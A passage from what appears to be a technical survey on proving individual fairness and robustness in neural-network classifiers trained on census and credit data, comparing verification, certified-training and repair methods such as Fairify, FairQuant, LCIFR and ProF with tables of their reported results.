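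It measures this difference by the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest version, this is the smallest average change per person that would make the records in the sample match another population. If γ is 0.05 and the sample has ten people, the changes can total at most 0.5. Each person's record could move by 0.05, or one could move by 0.5 while the others stay the same.

Let V(**x**, r) be an upper limit on how much the scores of records within distance r of **x** can differ. Interval bound propagation gives this limit quickly. For n people, the method then looks for the changes φᵢ that make

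(1/n) Σ V(**x**ᵢ, ε + φᵢ)

as large as possible, with an average φᵢ of at most γ. The radius is ε + φᵢ because a record may first move by φᵢ, and the method then compares it with similar records up to ε away. The maximum is an upper limit on the average gap in scores for every population within γ of the sample. A certificate needs the true maximum, since any other choice of changes could understate the gap.

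The paper compares data from different American states to choose γ. A developer who has only Californian records could measure the typical distance between other states' populations and use that as a guide. The largest distance was 0.15 for predicting whether someone is employed and 0.4 for predicting health insurance.

The guarantee applies to the average gap, which is a serious limitation for individual fairness. If nine people out of ten have a gap of zero and the tenth has a gap of 0.5, the average is 0.05. A certificate with a limit of 0.05 would be correct, yet changing only the tenth person's sex might turn an approval into a refusal.

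Sampling adds uncertainty. By the paper's formula, a sample of about 740 people is enough to keep the sampling error within 0.05 with 95% probability, but keeping it within 0.01 takes more than 18,000 people.

The method uses fast interval bounds, so it scales to networks with 4,096 neurons. The bounds loosen as networks grow, and they can be useless for networks not trained for certification. In tests on three prediction tasks, where such networks had only had the sensitive attribute removed, the upper bound on the average gap was at least 0.999. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so these certificates guaranteed almost nothing.

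### Enforcing fairness when the decision is made

Lenders can also guarantee attribute-flip fairness for every applicant without proving anything about the network. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) runs the network on an applicant's record with every combination of sensitive attributes and returns the majority decision. The network produces the same list of decisions for two applicants who differ only in those attributes, so they get the same result.

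The altered example network refuses an applicant with education of 0.45 when s = 0 and approves the same applicant when s = 1. Mohammadi and colleagues resolve ties in favour of the positive class, so the lender would approve this applicant for either value of s. The guarantee holds only when the network is used with the vote, and the amount of computation grows with the number of combinations. The method doesn't cover relaxed fairness, because applicants whose other features differ slightly can still get different majority decisions.

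### The methods compared

The sizes below are the ones the developers report testing. They used different computers and checked different properties, so the sizes are not a ranking. The label "complete" does not account for time limits.

| Method | What it proves | For which inputs | Complete? | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertiFair, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) | Similar people get the same decision | All pairs in the domain | Yes, for ReLU networks | Two hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons |
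| Fairify, Biswas and Rajan (2022) | Attribute-flip or relaxed fairness | All pairs, one part of the domain at a time | In principle, without rule-of-thumb pruning | 10 to 318 neurons |
| Benussi and colleagues (2022) | An upper limit on the gap in scores | All pairs within a chosen or learned distance | No | Mainly one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons |
| *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) | An upper limit on the average gap in scores | Populations close to a sample | No | Up to 4,096 neurons |
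| FairQuant, Kim and colleagues (2024) | Minimum shares of fair and unfair inputs | The whole domain, with some parts undecided | No | Up to 10,000 hidden neurons |
| Athavale and colleagues (2024) | Similar people get the same decision | Pairs with at least one confident decision | Nearly, with two classes; no, with more | Up to 50 neurons |
| SABRE, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) | An upper limit on the gap in scores | All pairs within a stated distance | No | Aircraft-control and image networks |

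## What have the checks found in classifiers trained on census data?

None of the twelve census networks that Biswas and Rajan collected is individually fair. With race as the sensitive attribute and a 30-minute limit, their tool, Fairify, found counterexamples to fairness in eight of the twelve and left four undecided. Across all three datasets in the collection, that run found counterexamples in 19 of 25 networks and left 6 undecided. A second run, with an hour per network and smaller parts of the input space, found counterexamples in two more of the census networks. Kim and colleagues later ran FairQuant on the same twelve with sex as the sensitive attribute and found counterexamples in all of them, including the two that Fairify had left undecided.

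| Network | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Fairify's verdict (race) | Domain proved fair by FairQuant (sex) | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 24 | 85.2% | Refuted | 90.7% | 3 seconds |
| AC2 | 100 | 84.7% | Refuted | 79.9% | 30 seconds |
| AC3 | 50 | 84.5% | Refuted | 33.3% | 37 seconds |
| AC4 | 200 | 84.9% | Refuted in the second run | 24.8% | 8 minutes |
| AC5 | 128 | 85.2% | Refuted | 19.1% | 4 minutes |
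| AC6 | 24 | 84.8% | Refuted | 58.8% | 10 seconds |
| AC7 | 124 | 84.9% | Undecided | 31.7% | 4 minutes |
| AC8 | 10 | 82.2% | Refuted | 66.5% | 11 seconds |
| AC9 | 12 | 81.2% | Refuted | 91.1% | 4 seconds |
| AC10 | 20 | 78.6% | Refuted | 87.7% | 5 seconds |
| AC11 | 40 | 79.3% | Undecided | 58.0% | 36 seconds |
| AC12 | 45 | 81.5% | Refuted in the second run | 70.8% | 1 second |

FairQuant left the rest of each domain undecided. Partly because of its limits on splitting, it found no region of the census domain in which every pair gets different decisions, so it proved 0% of inputs unfair for all twelve networks. On the COMPAS networks, where it left nothing undecided, it classified between 1.8% and 2.7% of the domain as unfair.

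FairQuant proved the smallest shares of the domain fair for the three networks with the most hidden neurons. These networks may be less fair, or FairQuant's bounds may be looser on larger networks. Size can't be the whole explanation, though. AC1 and AC6 each have two hidden layers with 24 neurons in total, and their accuracies differ by no more than half a percentage point, but FairQuant proved 91% of the domain fair for one and 59% for the other.

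As on German Credit, counting the parts that contain a counterexample makes a network look much less fair than measuring the share of the domain proved fair. For AC9, Fairify found a counterexample in 399 of the 741 parts it checked, or 54%, but FairQuant proved at least 91% of the domain fair. The two tools checked different attributes, so the comparison is rough.

Some of the pairs also describe unlikely people. Biswas and Rajan's printed counterexample for AC3 is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. Both have education code 9 and education number 14. If the codes follow alphabetical order, as they often do, code 9 means a bachelor's degree and number 14 means a master's, so nobody could have this record. The pair still disproves fairness over the domain that Biswas and Rajan defined.

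Published accounts of Fairify's results on AC7 conflict. *Correct-By-Construction* states that Fairify took 178.1 minutes to check 21 of 16,000 parts of this network's domain, refuting 15 and leaving 6 undecided. Biswas and Rajan report the same numbers for their second run, but in their results Fairify proved the 15 parts fair, and 178.12 is the average time per part in seconds. Their version is consistent with their one-hour limit, because 21 parts at 178 seconds each take about 62 minutes. *Correct-By-Construction* probably misread the table. Fairify never found a counterexample in AC7, even when Biswas and Rajan tried relaxed fairness and narrower groups of applicants. With sex as the protected attribute, FairQuant found 25,588 counterexamples in four minutes.

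### How many people are affected?

Ma and colleagues counted discriminatory instances among real records as a baseline before repairing a network. They also counted them among 100,000 records drawn at random from the whole domain. Their networks came from earlier verification work, and the census network's accuracy, 85.24%, matches that of AC1. *Correct-By-Construction* provides a comparison network with 124 hidden neurons, trained in the ordinary way and tested on about 6,500 records not used in training.

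| Records checked | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, whole dataset | 2.74% | 4.15% | 21.64% |
| Ma and colleagues, random records | 0.65% | 0.53% | 3.65% |
| *Correct-By-Construction*, test records | 3.64% | 3.36% | 3.20% |

Of the dataset's 48,842 records, 2.74% is about 1,340 people, or about 1,240 if Ma and colleagues counted only the 45,222 complete records in their training and test sets. For a lender with 10,000 applicants like the people in the dataset, the same rate would mean about 274 decisions that depend on sex. The percentage counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show whether the network favours men or women.

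Checking one attribute at a time misses some people. Ma and colleagues found that changing sex, race or both changed the prediction for 7.59% of the records. The separate figures for sex and race add up to only 6.89%, so at least 0.7% of the records, or about 340 people, get a different prediction only when both attributes change.

### Why do the percentages differ so much?

Real census records were about four times as likely to be discriminatory for sex as random ones, and about eight times as likely for race. Random records take any capital gain with equal probability, so large gains are common, and a large gain may be enough to settle the prediction whatever the person's sex. Real people are probably closer to the cut-off. On German Credit, however, Ma and colleagues found that only 2.60% of real records were discriminatory for sex, compared with 7.43% of random ones. Random records can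 therefore understate or overstate the problem, so testing how a network treats applicants requires records like theirs.

FairQuant proved that the network AC1 is fair with respect to sex on at least 90.7% of its input domain, so up to 9.3% could be unfair. Only 0.65% of the random records were discriminatory in Ma and colleagues' network. If that network is AC1, most of what FairQuant left undecided is probably fair.

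For age, the figures for real records are 21.64% and 3.20%, and they probably differ because age was encoded differently. A person passes the test for age only if the prediction stays the same at every age the test tries. If age can take 74 values, each person requires 73 comparisons, some of them between a 17-year-old and someone in mid-career. If age is reduced to "young" and "old", each person requires only one. *Correct-By-Construction* describes two-valued sensitive attributes as a common simplification, and Kim and colleagues used a two-valued age for German Credit and Bank Marketing. The networks also differ, but their results for sex and race are fairly close, so the networks alone seem unlikely to explain an almost sevenfold difference for age.

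Changing more attributes at once can push the percentage of records classified as discriminatory close to 100. *FairLint-DL* (2026) presents a tool that checks networks inside a programmer's code editor. The tool varied age, race, sex and native country together for 500 census records and classified 96.0% of them as discriminatory. It scores each record from 0 to 1 bit and classifies any record above 0.1 as discriminatory. If the score is the entropy of the decision over all combinations of these attributes, a record exceeds 0.1 when more than about 1.3% of the combinations lead to a different decision from the rest. The four attributes have more than 30,000 combinations, many of them very different from the person's actual attributes, so the 96% figure is less surprising than it looks.

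### FairNNV's scores before and after debiasing

Tumlin and colleagues report lower fairness than either of these flip tests. Their tool, FairNNV, computes exactly which outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs around a record. The score is the percentage of records it certifies as fair. They trained three census networks with designs from Biswas and Rajan's collection and checked 100 random records on each. With only sex changed, the scores were 89%, 87% and 88%. Checking each set of 100 records took less than a second.

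Taken at face value, these scores mean that changing sex alters the prediction for 11% to 13% of people, about four times Ma and colleagues' figure. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if 11 records out of 100 fail, the true rate is probably between 6% and 19%. The gap is even wider on German Credit, where 23% to 26% of records failed Tumlin and colleagues' check for sex.

The fairness scores are suspiciously close to the networks' accuracies. The census networks are 84.7%, 84.8% and 84.5% accurate. On German Credit, the accuracies are 76%, 75% and 74%, and the fairness scores are 74%, 77% and 74%. We would expect this pattern if the tool compared each output with the dataset's correct label instead of the network's original prediction. Every misclassified record would then fail, however little sex mattered. Tumlin and colleagues define fairness as getting the same output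 before and after the change, which would not have this effect, so settling the question would require checking their code. Until then, it is safer not to read the scores as rates of discrimination.

The checks also covered relaxed fairness, with tolerances from 0.02 to 0.1 on the numerical features. The scores fell as the tolerance grew, faster on the census data than on German Credit. Some of the failures may only be timeouts, because FairNNV stopped after 600 seconds and any record it had not finished counted as not certified.

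Tumlin and colleagues then retrained the census networks with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network learns to predict a person's sex from the first network's intermediate results, and training penalises the first network whenever the second predicts correctly. The usual measures of group fairness improved for all three networks. For example, the ratio between women's and men's rates of favourable predictions moved closer to 1 by 0.05 to 0.15. Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. But the debiased networks generally scored lower on relaxed fairness than the originals.

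Tumlin and colleagues suggest that debiasing works on the data the network has seen but fails in the gaps between those records, which a verifier also checks. Another possible explanation is that debiasing moved more people's scores towards the cut-off. Relaxed checks also fail for people near the cut-off, so the scores on those checks would fall without any increase in discrimination. A plain flip test on the debiased networks would help to separate the two explanations, but Tumlin and colleagues report the comparison only with tolerances.

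### Robustness to small changes

Researchers have studied robustness much less on tables of personal data than on images, and they usually measure it with attacks instead of proofs. An attack searches for a small change to a record that flips the decision, so it can disprove robustness but not prove it.

In Ma and colleagues' baseline, 2.74% of the census records were discriminatory when only sex was changed, and 3.26% were when weekly hours could also differ by one. The increase represents about 250 more people whose predictions flipped when both changes were allowed.

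*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares fully connected neural networks with kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to the training examples. It uses an attack that infers rules from the data and keeps only altered records that obey them. The neural networks were clearly more robust on the census data, but the kernel machines were more robust on the Bank Marketing dataset. The paper leaves the reason for future work, but the reversal is a reason not to choose a type of model for a loan decision just because it was robust on the census data.

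*Boundary on the Table* (2025) tests an attack that needs to see only a model's decisions, as an applicant might. On a dataset of credit card applications, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both traditional and newer models. A success rate is informative only together with the size of the changes, because every useful model has a decision boundary, and an attack that may change a record enough can always cross it. The attacker's aim also matters. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) includes attacks that push loans the borrower failed to repay towards the "fully paid" class, because a dishonest borrower would want that error.

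Benchmarks for such attacks now exist, among them *TabAttackBench* (2025), but there is no agreed way to score the results. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, point out that attacks designed for images often produce impossible records, such as a person with two occupations, and that evaluations often count these as successes. Their tool, AURORA, gives less weight to unrealistic changes. It allows a total distance of

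2C + Σ |median of feature j|,

where C is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numerical ones. Changes within this limit count in full.

Under one-hot encoding, changing a category alters two inputs, so each change uses 2 units of the allowance. All eight categorical features in the census data, including occupation, marital status, race, sex and native country, could therefore change at once without exceeding the limit. The limit helps to filter out impossible records, but it allows changes far larger than the small ones meant in the definition of local robustness. Silva and colleagues tried the tool on the detection of computer network intrusions, where an attacker may control many features at once.

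*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that provable guarantees often scale poorly to financial data with many features of different types, which limits their practical use. That may be true of a large bank's files, but it is less convincing for networks like the twelve above, since Ruoss and colleagues could usually check a census record in under a second. The lack of proved robustness figures for census networks probably has more to do with what researchers have chosen to measure than with scale.

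### Is Adult good evidence?

The counterexamples hold for the particular networks in which they were found, even if the dataset is flawed, but the percentages depend on who is in the data and what the network has to predict.

Ding and colleagues tested how much results depend on the 50,000-dollar threshold. They rebuilt the Adult dataset from the original survey, which gives exact incomes. Their version has 49,531 records and matches 13 of Adult's 15 variables exactly. They then varied the threshold from 6,000 to 70,000 dollars and trained a new model at each step.

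Accuracy and the gaps between groups changed substantially with the income threshold. Equalising groups' rates of favourable predictions reduced accuracy much more near 25,000 dollars, close to the median income of 26,000, than near 50,000. At high thresholds, so few people had the favourable label that comparing methods became difficult. Ding and colleagues conclude that the 50,000-dollar threshold often understates the problem.

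They measured group fairness, so their results don't automatically apply to the flip test, but the same thing could easily happen there. A threshold near the median would probably put more people close to the cut-off, where a small effect of sex is enough to flip a prediction. The 2.74% might then be higher, but none of the checks above varied the threshold.

As a replacement, Ding and colleagues published five prediction tasks based on the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The tasks are to predict whether someone

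- earns more than 50,000 dollars,
- has public health insurance,
- still lives at the address of a year ago,
- has a job, or
- travels more than 20 minutes to work.

The income task, ACSIncome, has 1,664,500 records for 2018 alone, each with ten features. It keeps Adult's income threshold so that it can replace Adult, but a free software package, folktables, lets researchers choose others. Inflation and wage growth have made the two classes more balanced. Giving everyone the same answer is right 63.1% of the time, compared with about 75% on Adult, which leaves more room for a model to improve on that baseline. The best model Ding and colleagues tried reached 79.7%.

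The tasks cover every state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on one state and tested it on another, its accuracy and group fairness could each improve or worsen, with no clear pattern. Even a careful measurement in California may therefore not hold in Texas, and a percentage from a 1994 national survey is even less likely to hold for a present-day lender's applicants.

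Researchers have been slow to switch to the new tasks. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the old Adult, COMPAS and a corrected version of German Credit as the community's de facto benchmark, though it also reports results on three of the new tasks. In verification, the distributional certificates described earlier already use data from different states, but Ma and colleagues still used the 1994 records in 2026. Keeping the old data lets them compare their results with earlier work on the same networks.

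## Can a network be trained or repaired so that the proof succeeds?

A proof can fail because the network treats similar people differently, or because the verifier's bounds are too loose to show that it treats them alike. Training can address both problems, and developers can also repair a trained network. So far, most of the resulting proofs cover individual people's records, not every possible applicant.

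### Certified training

Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the network's score moves away from the right answer for a record. Training for robustness minimises the worst loss near each record instead:

average over all training records (**x**, y) of max { L(f(**x**′), y) : **x**′ ∈ S(**x**) },

where L is the loss, y is the right answer and S(**x**) is the set of inputs that count as close to **x**.

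Finding the exact maximum loss is as hard as verification, so developers train on an estimate. Adversarial training attacks the network to find an **x**′ with a high loss, but that loss may be lower than the true maximum. Certified training computes the loss from the worst score that bound propagation allows, so the result is never below the true maximum. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes both approaches. Only certified training pushes the network towards a state in which the bounds prove the property.

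The example network from earlier shows the effect. Let w be the weight that both hidden neurons give to the sensitive attribute s, so that the score is

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + ws) − ReLU(x₂ + ws) − 0.6.

For the applicant at (0.7, 0.5), the true score is 0.1 for any non-negative w. But if s can be anything from 0 to 1, interval propagation gives a lower limit of 0.1 − w. With w = 0.2, that limit is −0.1, which is why the proof failed earlier. Changing w does not reduce the loss in ordinary training, because w has no effect on the score. Certified training uses the loss at the lower limit, which does depend on w. With the common logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)) for someone who should be approved, this loss is 0.74 when w = 0.2 and 0.64 when w = 0. Certified training therefore reduces w, and the proof succeeds once w is 0.1 or less.

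Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found the same thing in large image classifiers. Interval limits can be very weak on an ordinary network, but training with a suitable loss and schedule adapts the network until they are tight. During training, they gradually widened the set S(**x**) and shifted from mostly the ordinary loss towards the certified loss. Newer methods mix the certified loss with an adversarial one.

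The mix determines how much accuracy the developer gives up for provable robustness. Kaulen and colleagues found that progress on image data has stalled for larger changes to the input, where the 2018 method is still competitive. They also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the test data, which inflates published results. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best certified networks still have a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than adversarially trained networks, which come without a proof.

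Khedr and Shoukry applied certified training to fairness with two alternative penalties. The local penalty is the certified loss above, with S(**x**) as the set of people similar to **x**. It covers only the areas around the training records. In one of their checks, with a tolerance of 0.03, a network had no counterexamples near the training data, but only 66% of the parts of the whole domain were free of them.

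The global penalty uses two joined copies of the network to compute an upper bound on the largest difference between the scores of any two people in the domain. Khedr and Shoukry prove that the network is fair if this bound is zero. However, the bound omits the condition that the two people are similar, so it can reach zero only if everybody gets the same score. A useful network doesn't give everybody the same score, so a verifier has to check it after training.

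Those checks still showed a large improvement. On the census data, the share of parts without a counterexample to attribute-flip fairness rose from 1.77% to 97.86% with the global penalty and to 95.31% with the local one. For relaxed fairness, the global penalty raised the share from 6.4% to 100%. That last result has the drawback of relaxed fairness described earlier. If the verifier treated numerical features as continuous, age or weekly hours can no longer change the network's decision about anyone.

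### An encoder that maps similar people close together

LCIFR, which Ruoss and colleagues built, splits the network into two parts that different organisations can train. The organisation that holds the data trains an encoder, which turns each person's record into a list of 20 numbers and is trained to give similar people nearly the same list. The organisation that makes the decisions trains a classifier, which uses only this list and is trained to keep the same decision when the list changes slightly.

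Encoder training alternates between two steps. An attack first looks for a person **x**′ who is similar to **x** but whose list differs from that of **x** by more than a chosen distance in some entry. The second step adjusts the weights to shrink the difference, while keeping the lists useful for predicting income. The total loss is

prediction loss + γ × fairness loss,

where γ sets the importance of fairness.

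An attack can miss pairs, so this training guarantees nothing without a separate proof for each person. An exact solver first finds r, the largest distance between the person's list **z** and the list of any similar person, so all of those lists lie in a box of radius r around **z**. The solver then tries to prove that the classifier makes the same decision everywhere in this box, which is a local robustness property. If it succeeds, everyone similar to this person gets the same decision. The organisation that runs the classifier needs only **z** and r for its part of the proof, not the person's record or the rule for who counts as similar.

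The box also contains lists that no similar person has, so the proof can fail for someone the network treats fairly. This rarely happened on the census data. When only sex could change, Ruoss and colleagues certified 79.9% of the test records with γ = 0 and 100% with their method. When numerical features could also vary by 0.3 standard deviations, the shares were 47.5% and 97.6%. The certificates are local, so each new applicant needs a new proof.

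### Repairing a finished network

A developer may have a trained network but not all of its training data. Ma and colleagues developed ProF, a method that repairs such a network by changing its weights. For each repair, they selected 100 training records at random, along with 500 labelled records to help preserve accuracy on the census data. The aim is to guarantee that, for each of the 100 people, all similar people get the same decision.

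The first step uses bound propagation to compute a lower and an upper limit for each feature (an output of the last hidden layer) over a person's set of similar people. Training then narrows the gaps between these limits, measured relative to their original width, while keeping the loss on the 500 labelled records low. If all the gaps closed, everyone in the set would have the same features and so the same score. After 200 rounds some gaps remain, so this step cannot guarantee fairness.

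The second step changes only the last layer. A solver looks for the smallest total change to its weights and bias,

minimise Σ |Δwⱼ| + |Δb|,

such that for each of the 100 sets, either the lowest possible score is at least zero or the highest possible score is below zero. A variable that is 0 or 1 records which of the two applies to each person. The solver needs only one such variable per person, however large the network is.

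The result depends on how tightly the solver bounds the neurons' values. In the small network of Ma and colleagues, the score is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, the sensitive attribute runs from 0 to 8, and the other input runs from −1 to 1. Interval limits let h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 14, so the repair has to shrink both weights from 0.1 to about 0.036 to keep the score from falling below zero when both neurons are 14. But no input makes both neurons 14 at once. Under the linear limits described earlier, h₁ + h₂ is at most 19.6, and the weights only have to shrink to about 0.051. The true maximum of the sum is 16, which would allow weights of 0.0625.

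Linear limits are difficult to use because the worst features depend on the weights, which the solver still has to choose. Ma and colleagues solve this with linear programming duality. For fixed weights, finding the lowest score within linear limits is a linear program, and every such program has a dual, a second program with the same best value. Any valid solution of the dual gives a lower limit on the score, and the dual does not multiply the weight changes by the features. The solver can therefore search for the weights and the proof at the same time, and any solution it finds proves that all 100 sets are fair.

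None of the 100 sets remained unfair after repair, for any dataset or attribute. For the census network, repair fixed three sets for sex, two for race and 14 for age. The effect on the full dataset is more informative, with the share of discriminatory instances falling from 2.74% to 0.79% for sex, from 4.15% to 1.48% for race and from 21.64% to 0.83% for age.

Ma and colleagues compared ProF with three methods that offer no guarantee. The simplest fine-tunes the network on copies of records with the sensitive attribute flipped and the label unchanged. CARE looks for the neurons responsible for the unfairness and searches for better values for them. GRFT trains the network to give both members of a discriminatory pair similar outputs. Each cell in the table shows the share of discriminatory instances in the dataset after repair, followed by the network's accuracy, which was 85.24% before repair.

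| Method | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on flipped records | 2.95%, 83.65% | 5.56%, 83.58% | 8.14%, 84.51% |
| CARE | 1.89%, 84.39% | 2.69%, 84.52% | 5.60%, 80.78% |
| GRFT | 0.98%, 82.06% | 0.64%, 81.07% | 2.38%, 80.26% |
| ProF | 0.79%, 82.50% | 1.48%, 82.05% | 0.83%, 83.67% |

Fine-tuning on flipped records made the network less fair for sex and race, probably because this method fits each record and its flipped copy to the label separately and the loss doesn't penalise disagreement between the two. GRFT left fewer discriminatory instances for race than ProF did, but reduced accuracy by another percentage point.

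ProF's proof covers only the people similar to the 100 selected ones. At a rate of 1.48%, the prediction still depends on race for about 720 people in the dataset, so the repaired network is not fair to everyone. Testing on random records may also make the network look fairer than it is. Ma and colleagues ran four tools that search for discriminatory instances, which found on average only 5% to 16% as many as before the repair. But for race on the census data, one of the tools still found 74% as many.

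The either-or condition also does not require decisions to be correct. The solver can make a set fair by refusing everyone in it, including a person who should be approved, if this takes a smaller change to the weights than approving everyone.

### Starting fair and staying fair

In *Correct-By-Construction*, Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun aim to guarantee attribute-flip fairness for every possible applicant. They start with a provably fair network and train it in a way meant to keep it fair.

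A network whose weights are all zero is trivially fair, but it can hardly learn anything. Zhang and Sun therefore suggest tiny random weights, such as plus or minus 0.00005, and use Fairify to confirm that the network is fair. For the census data, Fairify proved the network fair on all 16,000 parts of the domain in 38 minutes, although it had not proved any trained network fair.

Training then uses randomised response, a technique from surveys in which people answer a sensitive question truthfully only with a certain probability. Each time training uses a record, it keeps the true sensitive attribute with probability

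p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1),

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise substitutes one of the other values at random. Here γ controls the amount of noise. With two values and γ = 0, the attribute becomes a coin toss.

The theory's central lemma guides the choice of γ. It concerns how a small change in one weight of a fair network would alter the score for each value of the sensitive attribute. According to the lemma, updating the weight preserves fairness if these effects are the same for all values or add up to zero. The developer therefore looks for a γ at which the effects cancel out on average.

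A very simple model, score = ax + ws, where the sensitive attribute s is −1 or 1, is fair when w = 0. A small increase in w raises one group's score and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the effects cancel only if p − (1 − p) = 0, which gives p = ½, the coin toss. In this model, then, the method works by making the sensitive attribute useless to the network, and a developer could get the same result by deleting the attribute.

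The coin toss gives exact fairness only on average, unlike deletion, because the tosses in a batch of 64 records rarely balance. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Zhang and Sun used, the first update would typically move w to about 0.0006 or −0.0006. Anyone whose ax is closer to zero than that would then get a decision that depends on s. Later updates tend to pull w back towards zero, but the noise keeps it from settling there.

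According to the theorem, the network after one update "is expected to be individually fair", and the proof lets the variance of the updates go to zero. Zhang and Sun bound the chance of a large deviation, and this bound shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero. The lemma also uses a first-order approximation, treating the score as a linear function of the weights during each update, and the small errors this ignores can add up over thousands of updates. These results therefore do not imply the final proposition, that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair.

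The lemma also assumes that, at the start, two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute get exactly the same score, but Fairify proves only that they get the same decision. Tiny random weights can easily give them slightly different scores on the same side of the threshold.

The proof for the starting network is also less impressive than it looks, because the network almost certainly gives everybody the same answer. Its accuracy on the census data is 75.4%, and 75.4% of the people in Ruoss and colleagues' test set have the lower income. The accuracies of the starting networks for COMPAS, the health data and the law students also match the share of the larger class to the decimal, so those networks almost certainly do the same.

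In tests of the trained networks, all of the roughly 6,500 census records passed the flip test for sex, race and age, and accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 83.3% after ordinary training. With no failures in 6,500 records, the true failure rate for similar people is probably below 0.05%. This is strong evidence about ordinary applicants, but it does not prove fairness for the whole domain. Zhang and Sun did not run a verifier on the trained networks because they regarded the networks' fairness as already proved. Such a check looks feasible, because FairQuant needed only four minutes for AC7, a census network with the same number of hidden neurons.

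One comparison with other methods also needs caution. For the law students, Zhang and Sun report that 25.6% of records passed the flip test for sex after ordinary training, and 51.1% after LCIFR. Ruoss and colleagues had already published the same two numbers as the shares of people they could certify when both race and sex could change. If Zhang and Sun took their figures from there, ordinary training may be fairer on this dataset than it appears, because a certified share can be much lower than the share that passes a test.

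### What does fairness cost in accuracy?

The cost on the census data depends mainly on what counts as similar.

| Method | What may differ between similar people | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct-By-Construction* | Sex | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| LCIFR, Ruoss and colleagues | Sex | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| LCIFR | Numerical features, by 0.3 standard deviations | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| LCIFR | Both | 83.3% | 81.3% |
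| Khedr and Shoukry, local penalty | The sensitive attribute | 84.6% | 83.3% |
| Khedr and Shoukry, global penalty | The sensitive attribute | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| ProF, Ma and colleagues | Sex | 85.2% | 82.5% |

Training a network from the start to ignore sex barely reduces its accuracy. Repairing a trained network with ProF to achieve the same property reduces accuracy more, perhaps because ProF has only 500 labelled records with which to preserve what the network has learned.

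A loss of two or three percentage points in accuracy matters because the networks were only 8 to 10 points more accurate than always predicting the lower income. The methods in the table that reduce accuracy the most remove roughly a quarter of that advantage.

The loss also falls unevenly. With the global penalty, Khedr and Shoukry's network predicted a high income for 18.1% of people, down from 20.8%, although about a quarter of the people in the data have one. Zhang and Sun examined 98 test records that their network got wrong and other methods got right, and all 98 people had the higher income. If the network were used to decide on loans, it would wrongly refuse these people.

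Developers can push fairness too far. When Ruoss and colleagues raised γ above 10, the classifier predicted the majority class for everyone. Khedr and Shoukry saw something similar on German Credit. With a moderate penalty, they certified 95% of the parts at 73% accuracy. With a penalty five times as large, they certified all of them, but accuracy fell to 66%, which is probably no better than giving everyone the same answer. They also report the share of favourable decisions next to the certified share, which makes such a collapse easy to spot.

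### Do robustness and fairness help each other?

Robustness and individual fairness have almost the same form, as *fAux* (2022) also points out, so a network can satisfy both. The LCIFR results suggest that adding fairness to robustness lowers accuracy and the share of records certified very little. Ruoss and colleagues certified 97.8% of the census records at 81.4% accuracy when only numerical changes were allowed, and 97.6% at 81.3% accuracy when sex could change as well, so nearly all of the loss came from robustness.

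Training for robustness can also make fairness easier to prove. On the health data, Ruoss and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier with two hidden layers on top of the encoder. This raised the share of people with a fairness certificate from 34% to 70.8%, while accuracy fell by 1.6%. The effect was much smaller for logistic regression, whose decision boundary is already smooth.

Fairness can conflict with robustness when it means equal results for groups. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) analyses a task in which the classifier only has to choose a cut-off between two classes. Suppose the classes are equally common, their values follow bell curves with means of 0 and 4, and the second curve is twice as wide as the first. The most accurate cut-off is about 1.66, but equal error rates for the two classes require a cut-off of 1.33. If an attacker can shift every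 value by 1, the cut-off with the fewest errors is about 2.24. Between 1.33 and 2.24, making the error rates more equal therefore moves the cut-off further from the most robust position, and vice versa.

Robust training may also leave a gap between groups almost unchanged. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained a small neural network on the census data without sex as an input, so it had attribute-flip fairness automatically. It still predicted a high income 18.6 percentage points more often for men than for women. An attack on the numerical features widened this gap to 24.2 points. Adversarial training prevented almost all of the widening but left a gap of 18.3 points on the original records.

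To narrow the gap itself, Rivas and Frank added a limit on the difference between the groups' average scores. At a middle setting, the gap fell to 10 points, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two income classes, fell from 77.5% to 74.3%. The limit also reversed another disparity, in how often the network recognised high earners. That rate had been about 9 points higher for men than for women, and it became higher for women by about the same margin.

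## Why would users want the properties to survive a model update?

A certificate holds for one set of parameters. Lenders change those parameters whenever they retrain a network on newer data, fine-tune it or repair it, and a single changed weight can be enough to break a proved property. Take the example network with the score

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.2s) − ReLU(x₂ + 0.2s) − 0.6,

which has attribute-flip fairness because the terms in s cancel. Suppose an update raises the second 0.2 to 0.35. For education x₁ and weekly hours x₂ between 0 and 1, the score is now x₁ − 0.15s − 0.6. An applicant with education of 0.7 and hours of 0.5 still scores 0.1 and gets approval if s = 0, but scores −0.05 and gets a refusal if s = 1. The same happens to everyone with education from 0.6 up to 0.75. A lender who checked only applicants with s = 0 would notice nothing, because none of their scores changed.

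### Three things an update can preserve

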